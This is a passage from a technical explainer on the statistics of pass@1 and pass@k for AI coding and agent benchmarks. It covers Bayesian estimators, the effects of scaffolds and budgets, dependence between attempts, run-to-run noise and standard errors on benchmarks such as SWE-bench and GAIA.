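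Their pass@1 estimate also averages 50% over many such days, which is the correct value. An average of pass-or-fail results is unbiased even when the attempts are related, as long as each attempt has the right probability of passing. So pass@1 depends less on independence than pass@k does. But related attempts make the estimate noisier, and in this example ten attempts on one day give the testers no more information than one.

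The estimator also doesn't correct for flaws in the tasks or the checker. If the checker accepts wrong answers, more attempts give a more precise estimate of how often the agent passes a faulty check. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks either.

When no attempt passes, the estimate is 0% for every k, but the true probability may be higher. An agent with p = 0.1 fails ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. The usual standard error estimate, which replaces p with c/n in the variance formula, is also zero in this case.

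### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian method that avoids this false certainty. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before any attempts. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c passes in n attempts, the average of the updated distribution is

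(c + 1) / (n + 2)

With 3 passes in 10 attempts, this estimate is 33.3% instead of 30%. With no passes, the estimate is 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark score and a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior is right.

If all models get the same number of attempts, n, the Bayesian score ranks them exactly as pass@1 does. Hariri and colleagues prove that the score equals 1/(n + 2) plus n/(n + 2) times the ordinary average, so it rises with pass@1.

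Bayesian scores are biased toward 50%. A model with a true pass@1 of 30% would get an average score of 43% with one attempt per task and 30.5% with 80 attempts. Like plug-in estimates, these scores are hard to compare when the numbers of attempts differ.

Hariri and colleagues recommend the Bayesian score over pass@k for ranking models because its rankings stabilize after fewer attempts. They tested 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per question, and counted how many attempts each method needed before its ranking stopped changing. On two of the competitions, the Bayesian method needed an average of about 44 and 27 attempts, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On the other two, pass@k often failed to stabilize within 80 attempts, and the Bayesian method was also unreliable on one of them.

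However, they defined the correct ranking as the one by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which is a ranking by pass@1. The experiment therefore favored the Bayesian score, which orders models the same way. The result is a good reason not to use pass@8 as a stand-in for pass@1. It matters less for estimating how often at least one of eight attempts will pass, since two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on that, as agents A and B do.

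Hariri and colleagues also objected that pass@k had no exact formula for its variance. The formula above gives the variance exactly, and Milletarì and Kundu describe it as a special case of classical statistical theory.

For pass@1, the Bayesian method mainly helps by measuring uncertainty better. Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. In one of their simulations, two models had true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the better model ranked first 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% took about 200 attempts per question.

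The method can also use results from an earlier version of a model as the prior. In simulations, a few earlier results per question improved the ranking when there were few new attempts. When there were more new attempts, using too many earlier results made the ranking worse because they outweighed the new ones.

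## Is pass@1 still well defined when one attempt is a long chain of actions?

Pass@1 is still well defined for an agent if every attempt at a task starts from the same state and every possible ending counts as either a pass or a failure. It doesn't matter that each action depends on the ones before it. Problems start when attempts affect one another or when testers leave some out of the count.

### How agents inherited the score

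The score came to be used for agents mainly through SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request and the project's code as it stood before the developers addressed it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked models for a patch, a file listing the lines to change, then applied it and ran the project's tests. They counted a task as resolved if all the tests passed, and reported the percentage of tasks resolved.

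The models in that paper wrote a single patch for each task, much as Codex had written a single function, rather than acting as agents. They worked from files that a search system had picked because they seemed relevant. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' own solutions changed about 33 of them. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Seven months later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let a model search the project, edit files and run programs in a loop before it submitted a patch. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.5% of the tasks this way. The paper's main measure was "% Resolved or pass@1", and its abstract reports pass@1 for both SWE-bench and HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging exercises. The term pass@1 was now used for whole sessions of work as well as for single generated answers.

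Later benchmarks still use pass@1. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI (2026), defines it as "solved on a single trial" and lists it beside pass@3 and pass^3, the chance that all three attempts pass. Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 62.1% on this benchmark when only the code's behavior counts, not its quality. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@1 for office work such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims.

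### What one attempt can contain

Anthropic describes a typical attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a SWE-bench task. The model looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the code, reran the script and submitted its patch after 12 steps. Other attempts took more than 100 turns. The model sometimes tried several solutions before settling on one. An attempt ended when the model decided it had finished or reached the limit on how much text it could take in at once (its context window).

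All of that counts as one attempt because the agent submits once and never sees the tests that decide the result. Defects4J, an older benchmark of software bugs, includes tests that expose each bug and validate a fix. As *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) points out, SWE-bench withholds such tests, which is closer to a developer's situation when someone first reports a bug.

The scaffold can add its own retries. SWE-agent checks each edit for syntax errors, discards invalid edits and prompts the model to try again. If the model's output is in the wrong format, SWE-agent prompts it again until the format is correct.

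A scaffold can even work through the whole task several times and submit only one of the results. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes how the agent OpenHands produced five complete trajectories per task and a second model, the critic, chose which patch to submit. The developers had trained the critic on earlier trajectories to predict from an agent's actions whether its patch would pass. OpenHands resolved 60.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one trajectory and 66.4% with five.

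Other developers have published similar pairs of scores. Anthropic got some of its Claude 4 results in 2025 by sampling several sequences and picking the best with an internal scoring model, according to a footnote quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*. Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* gives the figures. *Satori-SWE* (2025) used the same approach with a small open model, choosing among 50 candidates with a reward model and unit tests.

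| System, on SWE-bench Verified | One candidate | Best of several, as chosen by the system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 60.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Satori-SWE-32B | 35.8% | 41.6% |

Both columns fit the definition of pass@1, since each system submits one patch per task without seeing the hidden tests. But the columns describe different systems, and the system on the right costs several times as much to run. In AlphaCode's notation, OpenHands' scores would be 1@1 and 1@5. Interconnects called Anthropic's presentation arguably misleading because users couldn't use the higher-scoring version.

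The labels vary. *Satori-SWE* calls its higher score Best@50. *TestGRAD* (2026) uses its own checker to select one patch per task from those that six different agents had submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard, and calls the fraction of tasks resolved Pass@1. The software company Warp stressed that its 71% came from a "single-agent, single-attempt architecture".

SWE-bench describes the entries on its Verified leaderboard as ranging from simple agent loops to "multi-rollout and review type systems", where a rollout is a trajectory. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) examined fifteen of those entries and found that some generate several candidates and select one. So a score on that leaderboard doesn't necessarily come from one trajectory per task.

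Averaging over trials, by contrast, gives the agent no extra chances. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) computes pass@1 as the mean of five benchmark runs. An online reference page titled *SWE-bench* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is also an average over five trials.

### Model, scaffold and budget

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in three set-ups on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and the scores show how much a result depends on the scaffold.

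| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks resolved | Average cost of a resolved task |
|---|---|---|
| One patch from files a search system found | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

Small details of the tools also affected the results. The agent resolved 12.0% of the tasks with a search tool that showed results one at a time, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. With the search tool, it tended to page through every result, which could use up its money or context before it fixed anything.

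*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found similar gaps in the public record of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Across all models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard span 8.8 points.

These comparisons use entries that different teams submitted at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. One team may have put in more work. Even repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points, perhaps partly because developers keep changing their scaffolds. The controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues is better evidence that scaffolds cause large differences, although it covers only one older model.

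Liu and colleagues found that the better of two scaffolds with one model was sometimes the worse with another, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the scaffold. A pass@1 score therefore applies only to a particular pairing of model and scaffold. The pair often can't be identified from the record, because only 61 of the 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified carried a single usable label for the model.

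To compare models more directly, SWE-bench also runs them all in one minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line. The maintainers warn that scores from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold aren't necessarily comparable, since the two versions read the model's actions differently. Even within one version, a score measures the model and scaffold together, and the scaffold may suit some models better than others.

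The budget is also part of the system. SWE-agent could spend $4 per task, after which the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had made. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), agents had 45 minutes, and 328 of 8,707 attempts ran out of time and counted as failures. Suppose an agent would solve a task within 45 minutes in 50% of attempts, and would solve it in another 20% only if given more time. Its p_i is 70% with no time limit and 50% with a 45-minute limit.

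A larger budget doesn't always make a difference. For *TAU-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports raising the limit from 30 model responses to 100. Most attempts still finished within 30, and only one went past 50. Anthropic also added prompt instructions encouraging the model to write down its reasoning, which is another change to the system under test.

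A score is easier to interpret alongside its cost, because spending more allows more attempts, candidates and time. Princeton's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* plots each agent's accuracy against its token cost. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. Pass@1 can describe the system, but it is a mistake to credit the whole score to the model.

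### Dependence between actions

One objection to using pass@1 for agents is that it assumes independence, while an agent's actions depend on each other. An agent that opens the wrong file at step 3 may spend the next forty steps editing it. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect errors to cluster this way because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

The proofs behind pass@k do assume independence, but between attempts. They make no assumption about what happens inside one. To see why, write τ for a trajectory, P_i(τ) for the probability that the agent produces it on task i, and V_i(τ) for the verdict, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Then

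p_i = Σ P_i(τ) · V_i(τ), summed over all possible trajectories

In words, p_i is the total probability of the trajectories that pass. The dependence between actions is already inside P_i(τ). With the notation from the first section, where G_k is the model's response at step k and R_k is the environment's result,

P_i(τ) = P(G_1 | C_1) · P(R_1 | C_1, G_1) · P(G_2 | C_1, G_1, R_1) · …

Each factor is a probability given everything that came before it, so the formula holds whether an early mistake ruins the rest of the attempt or the agent always recovers.

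Suppose an agent first has to choose a file to edit and then write a fix. It chooses the right file 70% of the time, and its patch then passes 80% of the time. When it chooses the wrong file, it ends up with a passing patch only 10% of the time.

| File chosen first | Patch | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 1 |
| Right | Fails | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0 |
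| Wrong | Passes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 1 |
| Wrong | Fails | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0 |

p_i is 0.59, the sum of the probabilities in the two passing rows. It is an ordinary probability even though the second action depends heavily on the first.

The estimate is unaffected too. Each fresh attempt draws one row of the table and returns a 1 with probability 0.59, so the fraction of passes, c/n, averages 0.59 over many repetitions. With ten independent attempts, its standard deviation is about 16 percentage points. Both figures are the same for a model that writes a one-line function with a 59% chance of success. That model's answer is also a chain of dependent choices, as are answers to HumanEval problems, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

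The formula requires every trajectory to end with a verdict. Without a limit on time, money or steps, an agent might never submit anything, so testers need to set one and decide what happens when the agent reaches it. If the checker is a language model that may grade the same work differently each time, V_i(τ) becomes the probability that it passes the trajectory, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

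Dependence between actions does make it harder to calculate p_i from the success rates of single actions. In the example, the agent chooses the right file in 70% of attempts and writes a passing patch in 59%. Multiplying these rates gives 41%, but the agent does both in 56% of attempts. Testers avoid this problem by running the whole task and recording the verdict.

### Dependence between attempts

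Attempts at the same task can depend on each other if one of them changes what the next one starts from. Suppose an agent passes 40% of the time from a clean start, but keeps notes from its first attempt that raise its chances to 60% on later ones. Five attempts in a row would then average 56%, which is higher than the agent's 40% chance of success on a first try. The bias can also lower the average. If the first attempt leaves a hotel booking in the database, a later one may create a duplicate and fail.

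Testers prevent this by isolating attempts. Khanal and colleagues ran each one in a fresh copy of the task's files, and Li, Ko and colleagues reset the database and opened an isolated session, so that no records or side effects carried over. Testers can also isolate attempts by an agent with a memory. If people will use the agent with existing notes, testers can give it the same notes before every attempt and measure the pass@1 of that system.

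Some environments can't return to exactly the same state. Khanal and colleagues' research tasks use live web search, and a search result that helps on Monday may be gone by Friday. For such a task, p_i either applies only to a particular date or is an average over the test period.

A shared outage can make several attempts fail together even if each one started cleanly. Like the unreliable tool in the earlier example, shared outages make the pass@1 estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as users would face the same outages. An outage that comes only from the test set-up lowers the score below what users would get.

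### Attempts that crash or go missing

Testers have to decide what to do with attempts that never produced a normal result. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 50 passed, 30 failed and 20 crashed. If crashes count as failures, the score is 50%. If the testers discard them, it is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The second figure estimates a different quantity:

P(pass | no crash) = P(pass) / (1 − P(crash))

When the agent causes a crash, for instance by filling the machine's memory, the crash is part of its trajectory. The attempt should score 0 because a user would also have been left without a result.

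On long tasks, discarding attempts interrupted by a fault in the tester's own equipment can bias the score. An eight-hour attempt is more likely than a one-hour attempt to be running when a server goes down. If failing attempts tend to be the longest, discarding the interrupted ones removes more failures than passes. Rerunning each interrupted attempt has the same effect, since a long attempt is again less likely to finish without interruption. A fairer method is to discard the whole batch scheduled for the day of the fault, including the attempts that finished.

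*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* counts timeouts as failures in its pass@1, along with one attempt whose patch the software couldn't export. It excludes timeouts from some secondary measures. Based on its figures, excluding timeouts would raise a score of 50% to about 52%.

That study's pass@1 divides all passes by all scorable attempts. This equals the average of the tasks' pass rates when every task has the same number of scorable attempts, but otherwise it gives more weight to tasks with more scorable attempts. Suppose one task has three scorable attempts that all pass, and another has one that fails. Pooling the attempts gives 75%, while averaging the two tasks' pass rates gives 50%.

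Missing results also affect comparisons on public leaderboards. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* examined fifteen systems, for which 201 of 7,500 results had no patch, mostly because the system had generated none. The paper calculates each system's success rate over the patches that exist. In their audit of the leaderboard, Liu and colleagues count a missing result as unresolved, which matches the displayed scores. Neither approach fits every case, since 61 of the 201 patches were missing only because the submitter hadn't published a log.

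Sometimes testers drop whole tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says Epoch leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, and that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. An agent that passes 357 of 477 tasks scores 74.8%. Its score on all 500 could be anything from 71.4% to 76.0%, depending on the other 23. Scores on different subsets are all valid pass@1 scores, but for slightly different benchmarks, so a gap of one or two points between them means little.

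Leaving out a broken task can still be the right decision. When Anthropic reviewed failed attempts, it found some in which the model had behaved correctly and the environment was at fault, for example because the test software had applied a patch twice. A score that includes such failures understates how well the agent would do on a working machine. Testers should choose which tasks to drop without looking at which ones their agent failed, and they should publish the list.

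### Dependence between tasks

Tasks in a benchmark are often related. All 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects, so an agent that understands one project well may do well on hundreds of tasks. Pass@1 is still well defined, because an average over a fixed list of tasks doesn't require the tasks to be unrelated. But the score is a limited guide to performance on other software, because 12 projects are a small sample of the world's code, even if they supply thousands of tasks.

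Results can also be linked within a single benchmark run. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, but a server fault causes its attempts at 50 of them to fail. The expected score for that run falls from 60% to 54%. If all 500 results were independent, the standard error would be only about 2 points, so an estimate that assumes independence would greatly understate the uncertainty.

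The problem is more serious if the agent remembers earlier tasks. After it has fixed ten bugs in one project, it may find the eleventh easier, so p_11 depends on the order of the tasks. The score is still meaningful for that order, but another team that shuffles the tasks may get a different result. Resetting the memory between tasks makes each p_i independent of the order again.

### Retries need a reset and a checker

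Pass@k is harder to carry over to agents than pass@1, because people often read it as the success rate they would get by trying again. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, and describe the difference as the possible gain from retrying.

A user would need the oracle that the Codex researchers described to get that gain in practice. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) used the hidden tests to look for a correct patch among eight for each SWE-bench task, and it likewise calls the result "not a deployable selection rule".

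An agent's own judgment of whether it succeeded is unreliable. Anthropic observed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often believed it had succeeded when it had failed the tests. In data Jarmak presents on 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. A user who stopped at that model's first submission would never retry, so allowing five attempts would be no better than allowing one.

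An imperfect checker recovers part of the gain. Take a task with p_i = 0.4, and a checker that accepts 90% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones. On each attempt, the user accepts a correct result with probability 0.36, accepts a wrong one with probability 0.18, and otherwise tries again. After up to five attempts:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| User accepts a correct result | 65.3% |
| User accepts a wrong result | 32.6% |
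| User accepts nothing | 2.1% |

The pass@5 for this task is 92.2%. Choosing among the five attempts with the imperfect checker beats a single attempt, but the success rate is 27 points below pass@5, and the user gets a wrong result about a third of the time. A pass@1 of 40% needs no correction for checker errors, because the user takes what the agent delivers.

Retrying also requires a way to return to the starting state. A programmer can usually discard a bad patch and restore the old files, but a refund sent to the wrong customer may be impossible to reverse. The agent's second attempt would then begin with that money gone, whereas a benchmark restores the database between attempts and so counts the second as a fresh chance. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts at such tasks ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a user would see no sign from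 the ending that something needed undoing.

Jarmak describes a safeguard for one version of this problem, in which an agent crashes after sending a payment but before recording that it did so. The system assigns the operation an identifier before it starts. A replacement agent then retries with the same identifier, so the payment service can recognize the request and return the earlier result instead of paying twice. The safeguard can't recover a payment that went to the wrong person.

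Testers also need resets to measure pass@1 from several attempts, but they can do this in a copy of the system with fake customers and fake money. The user who relies on the score needs only one real attempt. For irreversible tasks, pass@1 therefore describes something a user can do, but pass@5 does not, because each of its five attempts must start from the same state.

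## How much does pass@1 vary from one benchmark run to the next?

An unchanged agent's score on a benchmark of 500 tasks usually moves by a point or two between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this with three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at both temperature 0 and the model's recommended temperature. Each of these 12 set-ups attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

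Within a set-up, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. The table gives the mean score over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
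| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow with the number of runs. For ten runs, it averages about three standard deviations, or 4.6 points at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. So if a paper reports an improvement from 31% to 33% based on one run of each version, the two versions may be equally good.

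The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The study's conclusion describes this figure as the largest gap between optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5, the chance that all five attempts pass, is larger. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, pass@5 is 52.9% and pass^5 is 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. The benchmark score for that setup had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points across runs, because tasks that switch from fail to pass mostly cancel out those that switch from pass to fail.

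### Randomness at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose for four of the six model-scaffold pairs and stayed the same for the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance.

The rounding differences and changing tool responses described in the first section both contribute to this variation. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines as saying that the rounding problem affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of the models on their own machines and used Devstral-2 through its developer's servers, and scores varied in both setups.

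In that study, two attempts at the same task always diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at the 9th token at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change a class in the web framework Django so that programmers could loop over its pages directly. Two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

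### How large the noise can be

For a fixed set of tasks, there is an exact formula for the noise. One attempt at task i scores 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). If results on different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The benchmark score is the sum of the results divided by N, and dividing by N divides the variance by N²:

variance of the score = [p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

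The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. The variance therefore can't exceed 1/(4N), and the standard deviation can't exceed 1/(2√N). An agent reaches this limit only if it has a 50% chance of solving each task. With 500 tasks, the limit on the standard deviation is 2.24 percentage points.

An agent's average score m gives a tighter limit on the standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)/N). The standard deviation reaches this limit when every task has the same p_i. For the 12 set-ups above, the limit is between 1.7 and 2.2 points, and every measured standard deviation is below it. Real agents' scores vary less than the limit because agents almost always solve some tasks and almost never solve others, and those tasks add very little noise.

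*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on realistic scenarios, reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. Fifteen cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

We can also calculate the variance of the score from pass@1 and pass@2. For a single task, pass@2 is 2p − p², which exceeds p by p(1 − p). The variance of the score is therefore (pass@2 − pass@1)/N. If an agent has a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@2 of 70% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points.

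Testers who have several runs can estimate the noise from the standard deviation of the overall scores, as in the table above. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, instead recommends calculating each task's variance from its own results and putting those variances into the formula. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimates from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of those from task-level results.

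Wang's method requires the randomness to be independent across tasks. If a server fault makes many tasks fail together, the score can vary by more than the formula predicts. Comparing the two estimates can help detect such faults if there are enough runs.

### Do longer trajectories make the score noisier?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer trajectories to increase the variance in pass@1, because an early difference affects everything the agent does afterward. Their experiment didn't compare tasks of different lengths, though, and the formula doesn't contain length. An early difference also doesn't always change the result, since two attempts can take completely different routes and both pass.

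Task length can affect this noise only by changing the pass probabilities p_i. Suppose an agent has the same probability of passing each of 500 tasks. If longer tasks lower that probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the standard deviation of pass@1 rises from 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. If even longer tasks lower it to 0.1, the standard deviation falls back to 1.3 points.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports data that fit this account. Two models with web search each made 64 attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GAIA's three levels require up to 5 steps, 5 to 10 steps, and any number of steps. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) can be calculated from the paper's published figures.

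| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o average p_i(1 − p_i) | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 average p_i(1 − p_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.08 | 62.3% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.06 | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 44.2% | 0.09 |

From level 1 to level 3, the noise per question roughly halved for GPT-4o and nearly doubled for GPT-5. GPT-4o failed almost all the long questions, so its results became more predictable. GPT-5 solved most level 1 questions fairly reliably but fewer than half of those at level 3, where the outcomes of more questions were uncertain. These results don't fit a general rule that longer tasks amplify variance, since noise would then have risen for both models, although the levels also differ in difficulty and level 3 has only 26 questions.

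*SaaS-Bench* shows that scores can vary widely between attempts at the same long task. It gives agents partial credit for each checkpoint they reach in business software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a task about a workplace grievance three times and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679, although the software started from the same state each time. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10.

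The paper attributes this to decisions that are hard to undo, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to recover. The paper adds that the variance is highest on complex tasks involving several applications, because they contain more such decisions.

All six of those attempts failed by the strict standard, which requires an agent to reach every checkpoint, so a pass-or-fail score would have been 0 each time. The best models fully complete only 3.8% of the benchmark's 106 tasks, so the standard deviation of their strict score can't exceed 1.9 percentage points if the tasks are independent. Path dependence can make partial scores vary widely even when pass@1 varies little.

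Long attempts are expensive, so benchmarks of long tasks contain fewer tasks, which tends to make them noisy. With the 20 tasks of SWE-Marathon, the maximum standard deviation is 11.2 points instead of 2.24.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), near-identical versions of a small model differed by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. The developers trained the versions separately, but they attribute most of the variation to noise in the evaluation.

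### If the benchmark had contained other tasks

A score that barely changes between runs may still be a poor guide to how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection. The uncertainty then has two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the attempts. With one attempt per task, the variance of the score is

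(variance of p_i across tasks + average of p_i(1 − p_i)) / N

Take agents A and B again, which both have a pass@1 of 60% on ten tasks. Suppose that in the larger collection, agent A has a 0.6 chance on every task, while agent B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are:

| | From the attempts | From the choice of tasks | Both together |
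|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Agent B | 0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

Agent A's score would vary widely if the benchmark were rerun, but agent B's would stay the same. After one run, someone who wants to know how the agents would do on ten new tasks should still be equally unsure about both. Averaging ten runs cuts the uncertainty to 4.9 points for agent A but leaves it at 15.5 for agent B.

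Knowing how much scores vary between runs is enough to judge whether another laboratory could reproduce a score on the same tasks. A claim about general ability must also account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and Wang criticizes benchmark developers who publish error bars based only on repeated runs. With one attempt per task, the usual standard error formula √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the score and N is the number of tasks, covers both sources of uncertainty. An agent that solves 60% of 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 points either way.

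Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can increase the variance across questions. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gives the more probable answer, so every p_i becomes 0 or 1. This removes the noise from the attempts but triples the variance of p_i across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 questions, averaging many attempts at the normal temperature could reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, whereas at temperature 0 it would stay at 5 points.

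Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance of p_i / (variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i))

Agent A has an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0, and agent B has an ICC of 1. On levels 1, 2 and 3 of GAIA, GPT-4o had ICCs of 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30, and GPT-5 had ICCs of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on level 3.

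A low ICC can mean that an agent is inconsistent, which is how Mustahsan and colleagues mainly interpret it, or that the tasks are all about equally hard for the agent. The lowest ICC they found was GPT-4o's 0.30 on level 3, but its score on those 26 questions would have a standard deviation of only about 4 points between runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5, which had twice the ICC. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its results varied little between questions or between runs.

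For the same reason, their advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises is too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 63.5%, both with web search. GPT-5's ICC was lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.74. But each model made 64 attempts per question, so variation between attempts added less than 1 point of noise to the 14-point gap.

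Their paper also gives a formula for the standard error that counts every attempt as a separate observation. Miller warns against this because repeated attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the formula would give agent B a standard error of 4.9 points instead of 15.5. The confidence intervals reported in their paper are much wider than the formula gives and match a calculation based on each question's average.

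Related tasks cause a similar problem. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for each pair of questions about the same passage:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − m)(s_j − m)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions in the same group, and m is the overall average. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. On DROP, the adjustment tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

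Software benchmarks have groups too, since the tasks in SWE-bench come from just 12 projects. At the extreme, if all the tasks from a project passed or failed together and the projects were equally large, 500 tasks would give no more information than 12. The standard error for an agent with a pass@1 of 60% would then be 14 points instead of 2.2. The actual standard error is somewhere between these figures, and even a clustered estimate of it is rough with so few projects. This clustering makes claims about other software less certain, but it doesn't affect the noise between runs on the same tasks.

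### Comparing two agents

To decide whether one agent is better than another on a fixed benchmark, testers can calculate how many runs they need. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference they want to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of runs of each agent:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

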